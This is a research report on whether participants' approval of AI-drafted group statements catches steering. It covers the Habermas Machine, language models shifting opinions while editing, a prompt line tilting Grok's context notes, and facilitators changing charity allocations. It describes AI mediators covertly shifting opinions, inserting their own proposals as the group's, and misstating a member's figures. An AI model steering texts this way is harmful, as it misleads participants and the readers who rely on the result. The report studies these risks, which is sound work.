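# Participant ratification of AI-drafted group statements as a check on steering by mediators and conveners

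## What ratification is and what it is meant to catch

Ratification is participants' formal approval of a text that they did not write, or only partly wrote. Deliberating groups usually end with such a text, which might be a list of recommendations, a policy or a paragraph beginning "we believe". Facilitators, secretariats and expert committees have traditionally done much of the drafting, and language models now do some of it too. Whoever writes the draft, organisers normally ask participants to approve it before publication, and rely on that approval when they call the text the group's view. It is uncertain how well this protects participants, because a draft can change what they meant in ways they may not notice.

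A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and usually trained further to follow instructions. It can condense hundreds of comments into a paragraph in seconds. It does not follow fixed rules that a reader could inspect, and two runs on the same comments can produce different paragraphs.

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary residents who meet to hear evidence on a public issue, discuss it and make recommendations to the authority that convened them. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*). Organisers choose members by lot and balance the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, region and similar traits.

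### From a question to a published text

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that consulted members of the US public on how AI assistants should handle requests for medical advice and produced written guidelines. The work was part of OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI (Moats and Ganguly, 2025, *Bringing AI participation down to scale*).

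The convener is the body that commissions or runs a deliberation and sets its question, evidence, timetable and rules. Here a funder and a research team shared that role. Participants gave their views in an online "collective dialogue", where many people answer the same prompts and react to one another's answers. An algorithm then picked out points of consensus by bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that people on different sides of a divide both support. A pipeline built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, turned those points into policy clauses, and the team assembled the clauses into a first policy. The pipeline was the mediator, the person or system that turns contributions into a proposed group statement. Experts and members of the public commented, the text went through further versions, and a final vote followed. Konya and colleagues ran the process three times; the other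 two subjects were vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They put the cost of a two-week run with more than 1,500 participants at around $10,000.

By the time of the vote, a ranking algorithm, a language model and a round of expert comment had all shaped the policy. A voter who disliked a sentence would have had trouble telling where it came from. The drafter is therefore best defined as whoever controls the wording put to participants at a given moment, since that control can change hands. In citizens' assemblies, members often keep this control. DemocracyNext, which advises on assemblies, writes in its guide that members mostly word the final recommendations themselves, although it also advises showing drafts to the commissioning authority and interested parties for comment.

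The last group is the outside audience, the people who were not there and who will act on the text or report it. Konya and colleagues hope that AI companies, governing bodies and diplomats will use the process. These readers cannot ask the 1,500 participants what they meant, so they must rely on the guidelines and the finding that these drew strong support across demographic divides.

### Where steering can enter

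Steering is a shift in the text or the outcome that the mediator or convener causes and that the participants' own reasons do not explain. It can start with the choice of question, before anyone has written anything. For the AI mediation experiments in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a language model generate candidate questions from a few examples, then vetted them, chiefly to avoid provoking offensive comments. The final set of about 5,500 questions included "should we lower the voting age to 16?" Such vetting is reasonable in an experiment, but a participant who thinks the real problem is how schools teach politics has no natural place to say so. A statement on the voting age can report everyone's answer accurately and still miss what mattered most to that person. A funder's outlook can similarly narrow the range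 of questions. Moats and Ganguly interviewed some of the OpenAI-funded teams and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions.

Whoever chooses an assembly's information kit and speakers can also steer its members. DemocracyNext recommends asking members whether they see gaps in the evidence and calling further speakers to fill them, but this helps only with gaps that members can think of. An AI system could take over part of the work of providing evidence. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss an "expert on tap" that would answer participants' questions from vetted material, and they warn of the risk of leading people to predetermined conclusions.

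Then the mediator writes candidate statements. In the Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system that both Tessler papers discuss, one model writes a set of perhaps 32 candidates, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. Tessler and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that the designers added no mechanism to make the set diverse or representative, beyond preventing exact duplicates. If all 32 candidates treat the voting age as a question of maturity, and none as a question of who will live with the consequences of today's decisions, the winning statement will be about maturity.

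An AI drafter can shift the opinion a text expresses even when told to preserve its meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models short human-written texts on contested topics and told them to turn the texts into better posts while preserving voice and meaning. They scored each text before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and measured the change. When one Google model, Gemma 3 12B, edited existing posts, the opinions moved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where they moved the other way. The other models behaved much the same, apart from a few combinations of model and topic with no reliable shift. The main analysis excluded edits that flipped a post to the opposite side, on the ground that no user would publish them, so it measured changes of degree, such as turning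 "might be a useful tool" into a call to embrace AI's potential. A participant may well accept such a change, since the text still supports their side. However, the models edited one person's text at a time, and a group statement has to merge several, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

A drafter can also leave things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)* compares 18 language models as summarisers of public comments. For two of its questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Every model's summaries captured the self-described minority less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question on tariffs and was about 0.02 for one on how AI changes life. These gaps are modest, and the scores come from another model, trained to imitate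 human raters, whose ratings correlate with theirs at only about 0.48. But the direction was consistent, and the gap almost vanished when the researchers compared randomly drawn groups instead. Omission is a particular problem for ratification because the people best able to notice a missing view are the people who hold it, and they have few votes.

Finally, some rule picks the winning text. Suppose five participants would score two candidate texts from 1 to 7 (the figures are invented). Four would give text A a 6 and the fifth would give it a 2, while all five would give text B a 5. A utilitarian rule, which adds up the scores, picks A by 26 to 25. A Rawlsian rule, which counts only the lowest score, picks B. Researchers tried rules of both kinds in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. The later system turns predicted scores into rankings and combines them by a ranked-choice method, which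 here would favour A, since four of the five rank it first. If the winning text were then put to a yes-or-no vote, A would probably get four votes out of five and B all five, enough in both cases for the 75 to 80 per cent that DemocracyNext recommends. The vote would therefore approve either text, and the participants might never learn that the choice of rule had decided between them.

The language model predictions used in the rule may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, as Tessler and colleagues (2026) point out. In a simulated election, this amounts to miscounting those people's ballots more often than others'.

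### Deliberate steering and unintended bias

Gemma's edits made posts less friendly to atheism, though nobody at Google appears to have intended this. The slant is also hard to predict from a model's own statements. When asked directly for a statement on atheism, the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied tended to produce favourable ones, yet their edits pushed posts the other way. Across all topics, the correlation between a model's stated opinion and the bias of its edits was only moderate (0.41). A convener will therefore learn more about an AI mediator's slant by measuring its edits than by asking for its views.

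Other slants come from an operator's instructions. The same researchers rebuilt a feature of the social network X in which Grok, a language model, adds context to users' posts. They ran it on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. On pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post, compared with more than half on pro-life posts. They then removed the four guidelines in X's prompt one at a time. A single line, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", accounted for the tilt. Without it, neither of the two biases they measured was statistically significant. Someone at X chose to include that line, but the audit does not show whether anyone there wanted a tilt on abortion.

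Deliberate steering and unintended bias look alike to participants, which is a good reason to define steering by its effect. Unintended bias isn't adjusted to the vote, so researchers can often measure it beforehand on test material. A convener who wants a particular text, however, can estimate what participants will accept and steer exactly that far. A well-meant mediator may do something similar. For example, Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine in 2024 to write statements that maximise endorsement. Approval is then partly a product of the training, which makes it weaker evidence that the text is faithful.

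Bias can also reach people's opinions before they vote. Tsirtsis and colleagues model an AI system that sits between people and passes on each opinion x as

m·x + (1 − m)·ν,

where ν is the opinion that the system leaves unchanged and m, between 0 and 1, says how much of the original survives. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, a view of 0.4 comes out as 0.43, which hardly anyone would notice. But people in the model respond to one another's altered opinions, again and again. If each keeps a weight λ on their starting view, and influence is evenly balanced across the group, the average opinion ends up shifted by

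(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times the one-off bias. For λ = 0.3 that factor is about 1.9, so a group that began at 0.4 settles near 0.46. In simulations on real network data, with biases estimated from the editing experiment, the multiple reached 8.9.

The model describes social networks over many exchanges, and a deliberation with one or two rounds of drafts would leave far less room for growth. But it does show how participants could sincerely approve a text and still miss the steering, since they would be comparing the final text with views the mediator had already shifted. Something like this may happen in live groups, too. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation (2026)*, which studies groups dividing money among charities, reports that AI facilitation could shift decisions without changing how much members agreed.

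### Why approval is offered as the safeguard

Given these openings for steering, asking the participants is an obvious remedy. They are better placed than anyone else to judge whether a text meant to report their views does so, and they can judge this without access to the model's workings or trust in the convener. The designers of AI mediation rely on this argument. Tessler and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that a mediator's outputs are proposals, which the human participants may criticise, refine and finally approve or reject. Enríquez and colleagues want language models kept at a distance from formal decisions, and consider it a violation of people's agency when a technology distorts the information they need or limits their options without their knowledge. A final human vote seems to provide that distance, but whether it also guards against hidden distortion depends on what the voters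 can see.

The argument for ratification is stronger for claims about a participant's own opinion than for claims about the group. Participants can't check a statement like "Most of us would accept a lower voting age if schools taught politics better" by consulting only their own views, because it is about other people. Members of a face-to-face assembly have at least heard each other. The Habermas Machine uses caucus mediation, in which participants deal privately with the mediator and not directly with each other, so they have little beyond the statement itself to judge it by.

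A yes can also mean several things. The endorsement question in the 2024 experiments was "do you personally agree with this statement?", and a person can agree with a statement that misreports the group's views. DemocracyNext tells assemblies that the vote is about whether members agree with the intent behind a recommendation, and that it need not be perfect. That is sensible advice for a group with a deadline, but such a vote is weak evidence that members endorse the exact wording, which outside readers will later rely on.

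### Three conditions

Approval can catch steering if participants can notice a distortion, they have an alternative to the draft, and their objections change the text. A procedure can meet one of these conditions and fail the others, so this report uses them to organise its review of experiments, voting rules and assembly practice.

In the medical policy example, most participants might write that an AI assistant should tell people to see a doctor, while the draft clause reads "may suggest seeing a doctor". To notice the change, a participant has to remember the original comments or have them to hand, and read closely enough to catch one verb among many clauses. If the only alternative is no policy, a participant who notices the change but thinks a weak clause is better than none will vote yes, and the count will not distinguish that vote from an enthusiastic one. The last condition concerns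 what happens to objections. Participants might vote on an amendment that restores "should", or they might send a comment to the drafter, who decides what to do with it. In a plain final vote, 20 per cent could object to that one verb and the clause would still pass unchanged with 80 per cent approval.

Steering through the question or the evidence is harder to catch at this stage, since every word of the final text may be accurate. Participants have to object to the framing earlier, and the procedure has to allow it. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* asks researchers to treat framings as legitimate topics of discussion, so that the people they consult can shape the agenda as well as contribute within it. A convener who accepted that would have to let participants rewrite the question while there was still time to deliberate on the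 new one.

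## Critique-and-revise rounds in AI mediation experiments

Participants can also object to a draft before it becomes final. In a critique round, they comment on the draft and the drafter revises it. Tessler and colleagues published the best-known experiments on such rounds with an AI drafter, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* in 2024. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models in democratic debate, calls the machine probably the most influential application of AI-mediated deliberation. The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, who worked in groups of up to five and spent about 15 minutes on each question.

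### A predecessor without critiques

Much of the same team had built a simpler mediator two years earlier. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, gave extra training to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model of that year with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They recruited 3,211 people in 746 groups. Group members each wrote a short opinion, from which the model wrote 16 candidate statements. A reward model, a second language model trained on participants' ratings, then predicted how far each member would agree with each candidate. A formula combined these predictions into one score per candidate:

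W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of the n members, and α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied members. The formula is equivalent to the utilitarian rule at α = 0, gives the geometric mean at α = 1 (as a limit), and is nearly equivalent to the Rawlsian rule when α is very large. In the earlier example, where text A scored 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2 and text B scored 5 from everyone, B already wins at α = 1, by 5 to about 4.8. In the team's own evaluations, however, the choice of formula did not reliably change the average or the lowest agreement.

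Participants rated the statements from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality, but they could not ask for changes. In more than 70 per cent of comparisons, they preferred the trained system's statements to those of Chinchilla without the extra training. On questions that had split a group beforehand, all members at least mildly agreed with the same statement in 40.8 per cent of rounds.

The most useful result for ratification comes from a test in which the researchers had the model write some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling the participants, and then asked all five members to rate them. Those whose opinions were left out agreed less with the text, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same as everyone else did. Approval therefore responds to omission, but weakly, so a person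 whose agreement drops from 6 to 5.5 would still vote yes. In many groups someone else presumably held a similar opinion, so the average may understate the effect on a person whose view nobody shared. These participants also could not use the ratings to tell the mediator what it had missed.

### From private opinions to a first winner

In a Habermas Machine session, the researchers first choose a question. Participants say how far they agree with a position on it, then each write a short opinion without contact with the other members. They control every word of these opinions, but cannot change the question or respond to anyone else's reasons.

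The machine's first model then writes candidate group statements. Participants influence this step only through what they have already written, while the designers decide what kind of statement the model should aim for. The machine looks for common ground, but *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different prompt could make it highlight disagreement. A group divided over the voting age could get a statement about their shared wish for better civic education, or a list of the points they disagree on. Both could be accurate, and participants have no say in which they get.

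The model can also add ideas of its own. In a session on compulsory voting in the paper's supplementary materials, the first winning statement mainly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout, which none of the participants had suggested. An outside reader of the statement would take this proposal for the participants' own, though it came from the AI mediator. Human mediators propose compromises too, and the group may have welcomed the idea.

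Next, the reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. It reads the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and gives the candidate a score s. The researchers trained it on real rankings, using a standard model of paired choices in which the chance that a person prefers text i to text j is

1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a one-point lead means about 73 per cent. Participants have no control at this stage and do not see the predictions. A wrong prediction about one member's preferences can therefore eliminate a text without that member learning that it existed. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that future systems could display the predictions and let people correct them during the deliberation.

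The machine treats the predicted rankings as ballots and counts them by the Schulze method. For each pair of texts, this method counts how many ballots rank one above the other, and a text that beats every rival head to head wins. If the results form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its weakest victory. The researchers chose it partly because it is hard to manipulate with near-copies. Adding slight variants of a text neither splits nor multiplies that text's support. This protection is useful when a language model writes the candidates, since the model may well produce many that are nearly identical, but it does not help a position that appears in none of them.

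Participants vote only after the machine has generated candidate statements and run a simulated election among them. It does this four times, and the participants rank the four winners. The Schulze method combines their rankings, and the top statement becomes the initial group statement. The participants thus decide the result, but from a shortlist that the machine has drawn up. If each run starts with 32 candidates, they see four statements out of 128. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which treats the problem as one of voting theory, asks whether four such statements are enough to find common ground when the range of possible statements is practically infinite.

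It is technically possible to let more parties write candidate statements. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users and can add a candidate statement of their own if they judge that an important position is missing. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could not add a fifth statement to the four candidates.

### The critiques and the final choice

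Each participant then writes a critique of the winning statement, which can approve of the text, object to it or suggest improvements. Participants again control every word they write, but not how the machine uses the critiques. It writes revised candidates from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and runs them through the same selection process. Participants rank the revised texts as they ranked the first set.

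A critique is therefore a request to the drafter. In the Habermas Machine, a member who wants "should consider lowering the voting age" changed to "should lower the voting age" can only ask for the change and hope that one of the new candidates contains it. An amendment right would let the member put that wording to a group vote against the draft. The revisions can be slight, as in the session on compulsory voting, where the new candidates all changed only minor details of the first winning statement. Four of the five members in that session ended up against fining people who do not vote, and the fifth still disagreed.

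Finally, participants choose between the initial winner and the revised winner. If they reject the revision, they revert to another text by the same mediator. A member who thinks both texts misrepresent the group can only pick the less bad one, and their vote counts as a preference for it.

### What participants preferred

In a separate comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's text by 56 per cent to 44 per cent. They also rated it clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were untrained people drawn from the same pool as the participants, and their texts did not go through a critique round. The result therefore shows that the machine writes somewhat more popular first drafts than a member of the public. It does not show how the machine compares with a professional facilitator, or whether critiques would help a human drafter as much.

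The evidence on critiques comes from participants' final choice between the initial and revised texts. In three cohorts, they preferred the revised text in 64 to 68 per cent of choices. They also chose the final group text as the best expression of their own view in 66.6 per cent of rounds, a high share for a text written to suit several people at once. In the other third of rounds, a participant did not see the final text as the best expression of their view, even though such statements typically begin with "we".

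Groups also became less divided over the questions. People who only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, did not converge, so the mediated procedure seems to have made a difference. Human mediators increased agreement by about as much as the machine did, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to AI. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

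Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that, in surveys afterwards, participants mostly felt they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view. These answers are good evidence that the procedure was not unpleasant or coercive. They are weaker evidence about steering, because a person who does not notice a shift in wording has no reason to feel pressured by it.

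Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related doubt in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by a research group that works on AI and political philosophy, reports their argument that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method and the tuning of its models. If participants see the machine as a neutral calculator, they may read its statements less critically than they would read a person's. The comparison with human mediators could then partly reflect participants' beliefs about who wrote the statements.

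### Why the critiques carry information

Participants might have preferred the revised text even if their critiques did not improve it. They had just spent several minutes finding fault with the first winner, which could make any alternative look better. They might also have expected a second version to be better, particularly after working on it themselves. A second round of drafting also gives the AI more attempts, some of which could be better by luck.

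Tessler and colleagues ran a control in which one mediator received the participants' critiques and another did not. Participants preferred the text from the mediator that received them. They had done the same work in either case, so effort and expectation could not explain the preference. Both mediators could use the original opinions, so the critiques must have contained something useful that the opinions lacked.

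For example, someone who writes in favour of votes at 16 may not think to mention political education. When a draft makes the lower age conditional on better teaching, they discover that they object to the condition. No mediator could reliably have inferred this from the first opinion, because the participant had not yet considered the matter. This is an advantage of critique over a single round of opinions followed by a vote. Critique also partly meets the third condition for catching steering, that objections change the text, because the critiques demonstrably affected what the mediator wrote.

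The control does not show whether critiques remove a slant. Suppose a group's average view on lowering the voting age is 0.4, on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and a slanted mediator writes a first statement at 0.5. After seeing the group's critiques, the mediator revises the statement to 0.45. A second mediator with the same slant, which never sees the critiques, stays at 0.5. Participants prefer the statement at 0.45, so the control shows that critiques matter, but that statement still overstates the group's support by 0.05.

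The mediator could even keep all of its slant. It might respond to the critiques by adding a missing argument and repairing a clumsy sentence, while leaving the overall position at 0.5. Participants could reasonably prefer that text too, because it is better written and mentions more of their concerns. The pattern in the votes would look the same as if the mediator had corrected its slant. (These figures are invented, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the Habermas Machine leans towards a lower voting age.)

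Both options in the final choice come from the same mediator, so comparing them can't reveal a slant they share, however large it is. The published design varies whether the mediator has access to critiques, but not the mediator's slant. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often participants would object to a slanted draft, or how much of the slant their objections would remove.

*The Deliberative Deficit* calls the Habermas Machine result underdetermined, without claiming that it is wrong, because the machine works by predicting which framings will rank highly among people who differ. High approval could come from a text that combines the members' reasons, or from a framing that each of them finds agreeable for reasons the text leaves out. The critique control makes the first explanation more plausible, since the machine evidently used what people wrote, but it does not rule out the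 second.

### Minority views and the test for bias

Tessler and colleagues looked for unequal treatment in the texts. They turned opinions and statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then identified a direction from the "no" answer to the "yes" answer, for instance from "Voting should not be compulsory" to "Voting should be compulsory". Most group statements fell between the opinions the machine had used to write them, as expected of a compromise.

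The team used the embeddings to estimate the weight of minority opinions in the group statements. It was 0.29 in the initial statements, roughly in proportion to the minority's size, and rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Minority members probably have more to object to in a first draft, so a mediator that responds to objections will tend to move the statement toward their views. This suggests that AI mediation need not drown out dissent, since even a lone dissenter in a group of five, who would lose any vote, can change the wording.

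It is less clear whether the extra weight is fair. It could reflect the strength of the minority's reasons, in which case the critique round is doing what deliberation should do. But if it comes from a habit of the model, such as adding a conciliatory sentence for every complaint, the mediator would be steering the text towards the minority. The figure is consistent with both explanations. The majority might not notice the difference, since a text with a minority weight of 0.36 is still mostly theirs.

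The embedding measure can also miss differences in framing, because it reduces each text to a position between yes and no. Two statements could have the same position even if one treats the voting age as a question of maturity and the other as a question of who will live with today's decisions. A mediator that consistently chose the first framing would pass the test. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the measure is imperfect, since common ground often involves new framings that go beyond a simple aggregation of the original opinions.

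A separate analysis tested whether any bias in the machine's statements was related to how participants changed their minds. It found no statistically significant relationship (b = 0.11, P = 0.152). If there were no relationship, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 15 per cent of the time. However, the result does not show that the relationship is zero. If the estimate's error is roughly normal, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with no effect or with one more than twice the size of the estimate.

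The analysis is best read as a failure to find bias in one system. It relied on whatever lean the machine's statements already had, and if that lean was slight, participants had little to follow. A system with a stronger lean, or one deliberately slanted, might move people much further. The test also measured changes of opinion rather than approval, and people could approve a slanted text that was close enough to their views without changing their minds.

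### Reimplementations and later reassessment

The Habermas Machine of 2024 ran on versions of Chinchilla, which are several generations behind the models available to conveners in 2026. Newer models would probably write better statements, but they would not necessarily predict preferences better. In the team's test, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model without special training, predicted participants' rankings less accurately than the machine's reward model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Tessler and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's training on human preference data from the same task. They also report that the simulated election accounted for the high endorsement more than the quality of the writing model did.

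An independent reimplementation found less benefit from adding candidates to the simulated election. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses a version of the machine as a baseline for another method, runs it on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, and varies the number of candidates from 1 to 50. It scores the statements by perplexity, a measure of fit based on a language model's probabilities, where lower is better. Longer lists of candidates did not improve the scores. Perplexity under Gemma was 15.54 with one candidate, 19.61 with 20 and 15.55 with 50, and scoring with Llama, an open model from Meta, showed no clear trend either.

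The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the reimplementation had no live participants and perplexity may be only a loose measure of what people would endorse. Still, the reimplementation suggests that the 2024 system's success may depend on its particular training, and that a convener who builds a similar procedure from off-the-shelf models should not assume the same results. The comparison covered only single statements written from initial opinions, so it has no bearing on critiques.

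Other critics question the Habermas Machine's aim. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), examines the idea of deliberative democracy built into it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that the optimisation target, training data and aggregation method all carry assumptions about what deliberation is for. Drawing on this and similar critiques, the 2026 paper argues that participants should be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions. The Habermas Machine's critique round lets people contest a draft and sometimes reshape it, but offers little help with tracing, since participants see new candidates without learning which critique led to which change.

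In their 2026 reassessment, Tessler and colleagues are cautious about moving from small groups to large ones. Each member of a group of five can compare the statement with their own opinion and see whether their critique had any effect, but nobody can read all the contributions from 1,000 people. At that size, even an expert would struggle to tell whether a sentence in the statement rests on an opinion that the model invented. Tessler and colleagues also expect that a system seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements, which few participants would have reason to criticise because they would contain so little to dispute.

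The paper proposes splitting large groups. A thousand residents, for example, could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could check their own table's statement closely and compare it with the versions higher up. They could also use critiques written by a language model, which helped people find more flaws in text summaries in earlier research that the paper cites. Neither idea has been tested in a large deliberation of this kind, and AI-written critiques would introduce another system whose slant participants could not easily see.

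The experiments also depended on participants writing sincerely. No policy was at stake, so they had little to gain by exaggerating. In a real consultation, members who knew that critiques give the minority more weight would have a reason to exaggerate their objections, and organised groups could coordinate theirs. Tessler and colleagues call for adversarial testing of how far such tactics could shift a statement.

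## Evidence that participants approve of AI mediation that shifts outcomes

To learn whether people approve of mediation that changes what they decide, researchers need to compare groups that do the same task with and without a mediator. Aaron Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Their AI facilitator took part in a live chat, where it restated members' views and looked for agreement, as a mediator does before drafting a group statement, though it did not write a statement itself.

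### Dividing $7,200 among charities

Parisi and colleagues ran two studies in November 2025, with 879 participants (846 different people, as some took part twice) in groups of three. In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the split in a text chat for up to five minutes, and then privately made a final allocation. The researchers donated $7,200 to nine charities based on these allocations. They gave more weight to groups that agreed more, so participants had reason both to take the task seriously and to converge.

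The first study, with 204 participants, compared three commercial models as facilitators: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The second, with 675 participants, used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that watched for problems, such as hasty agreement, and usually responded with a question. The researchers told both facilitators to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

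Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. On a 0–100 scale, agreement rose during discussion by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement. Participants nevertheless preferred the facilitated rounds (p < 0.001). Those who said beforehand that the allocations mattered to them were less likely to prefer the round without a facilitator (r = −0.32), so indifference to the result does not explain the preference. A sizeable minority preferred to talk without the AI, often because their group already agreed.

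The facilitators also changed how participants divided the money. In the second study, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was about 33 per cent, and 5.5 points is a sixth of that. A convener who looked only at the agreement scores would have concluded that the facilitators made no difference.

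The researchers planned the study around agreement and describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, and some would look striking by chance. But the result for the women's charity met a threshold of p < 0.001, at which the chance of even one false positive among 18 comparisons is below 2 per cent. If the researchers counted the three members of a group as separate observations, however, the test overstated the evidence, because members usually ended with very similar allocations. The shift is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

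### How a facilitator can move a decision

Parisi and colleagues suggest from the transcripts that facilitators shift allocations by repeating outlier proposals and making them look more official. In one discussion from the first study, a group was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member suggested 40/40/20. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change it. Gemini, the facilitator, restated both splits, and the first member said that 50/50 for the animals would be fine too. Gemini then asked the group to confirm 50/50/0, so a split that one member had been willing to drop became the proposal everyone had to respond to. It then announced a unanimous decision. The group might have ended there anyway, since all three members favoured animals and Gemini had twice invited them to make a case for the orphans.

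In another transcript, GPT-5 mini offered a group three ready-made splits before anyone had proposed one, and a member picked "option b". It later averaged the members' numbers into a combined proposal, but got one member's numbers wrong. That member had typed them in the wrong order, then clarified that they wanted 20 per cent for a rainforest charity and 40 per cent for each of the other two. GPT-5 mini still counted 40 per cent for the rainforest and 20 per cent for humanitarian aid in Sudan. Its last proposal gave the rainforest 21 per cent and Sudan 45, when the correct figures would have been about 14 and 52. The discussion ended four seconds after that proposal, so members had almost no time to notice the error, although they could ignore the proposal in their private allocations.

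Repetition of unusual proposals can't fully explain the result for the women's charity. Such proposals can be high or low, so repeating them lowers a charity's average only if the low ones are more common or are repeated more often. The larger shift also came from the facilitator that asked questions, although summaries are the more obvious way to repeat a proposal.

Questions may have worked differently. The questioner most often reported, 636 times, that participants agreed too early or without giving reasons. In an unfacilitated group, one participant called the women's charity "too vague" and wanted to know how the money would be used. If requests for reasons brought out more doubts like this, part of the 5.5 points came from participants' own reasons rather than steering. A good human facilitator might have had the same effect, but the study had none, so it can't show whether the shift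 is specific to AI.

### Inclusion and the limits of the charity study

Participants who preferred a facilitator often gave inclusion as a reason. Parisi and colleagues coded this reason in participants' written answers 90 times for the summariser and 106 times for the questioner. Yet members did not contribute more equally with a facilitator, a mismatch the researchers call an "illusion of inclusion". The variance in the number of messages per member was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the questioner. The three members together sent about 14 messages per discussion with either facilitator, compared with 15 without one.

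That phrase may be too strong. A count of messages misses the quiet member whose one comment the facilitator takes up and the others then discuss. It is also unclear how much more included participants felt. When asked after each round whether they had felt heard, they gave an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. The paper also reports greater trust in the facilitated process, but its questionnaire had no direct question about trust, and satisfaction averaged 4.5 in all three conditions. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that participants preferred facilitation which changed where the money went.

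This preference falls short of ratification. Participants compared rounds and set their own allocations, but they did not vote on a written text or learn that the facilitator might have shifted the result. Five minutes was also too short for much scrutiny. A group that met for several weekends could compare a facilitator's summary with its own notes, though it would also hear many more summaries.

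### Edited texts that writers accept

Experiments on writing more closely resemble the approval of a text. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models editing posts shifted the opinions they had been told to preserve, though this result depends on how the researchers scored opinions. For each topic, they took human-written texts that people had already labelled as for or against and computed the average embedding of each side. Five classifiers, each built on a different embedding model, then scored new texts from 0 to 1 according to which average they resembled more. The researchers gave more weight to the classifiers that did better on texts held back for testing. They then used a statistical model to estimate the average change in score from original to edit, allowing for differences between the source posts and between three wordings of the instruction.

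The classifiers seem to have reacted to opinion rather than to polished prose. To check this, the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the models' instructions. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. More forceful writing alone would not explain the bias either. The samples were balanced between posts for and against, so making every post more forceful would have moved the two sides apart and left the average about the same.

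No writer read or approved those edits, but writers in a much larger experiment did read and approve the AI's text. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the researchers told participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

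Participants changed the AI's paragraph in only 23 per cent of cases, usually slightly. They then preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as more extreme in their political opinions (by 4.5 points), more confident (by 7.8) and less angry (by 3.7). The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

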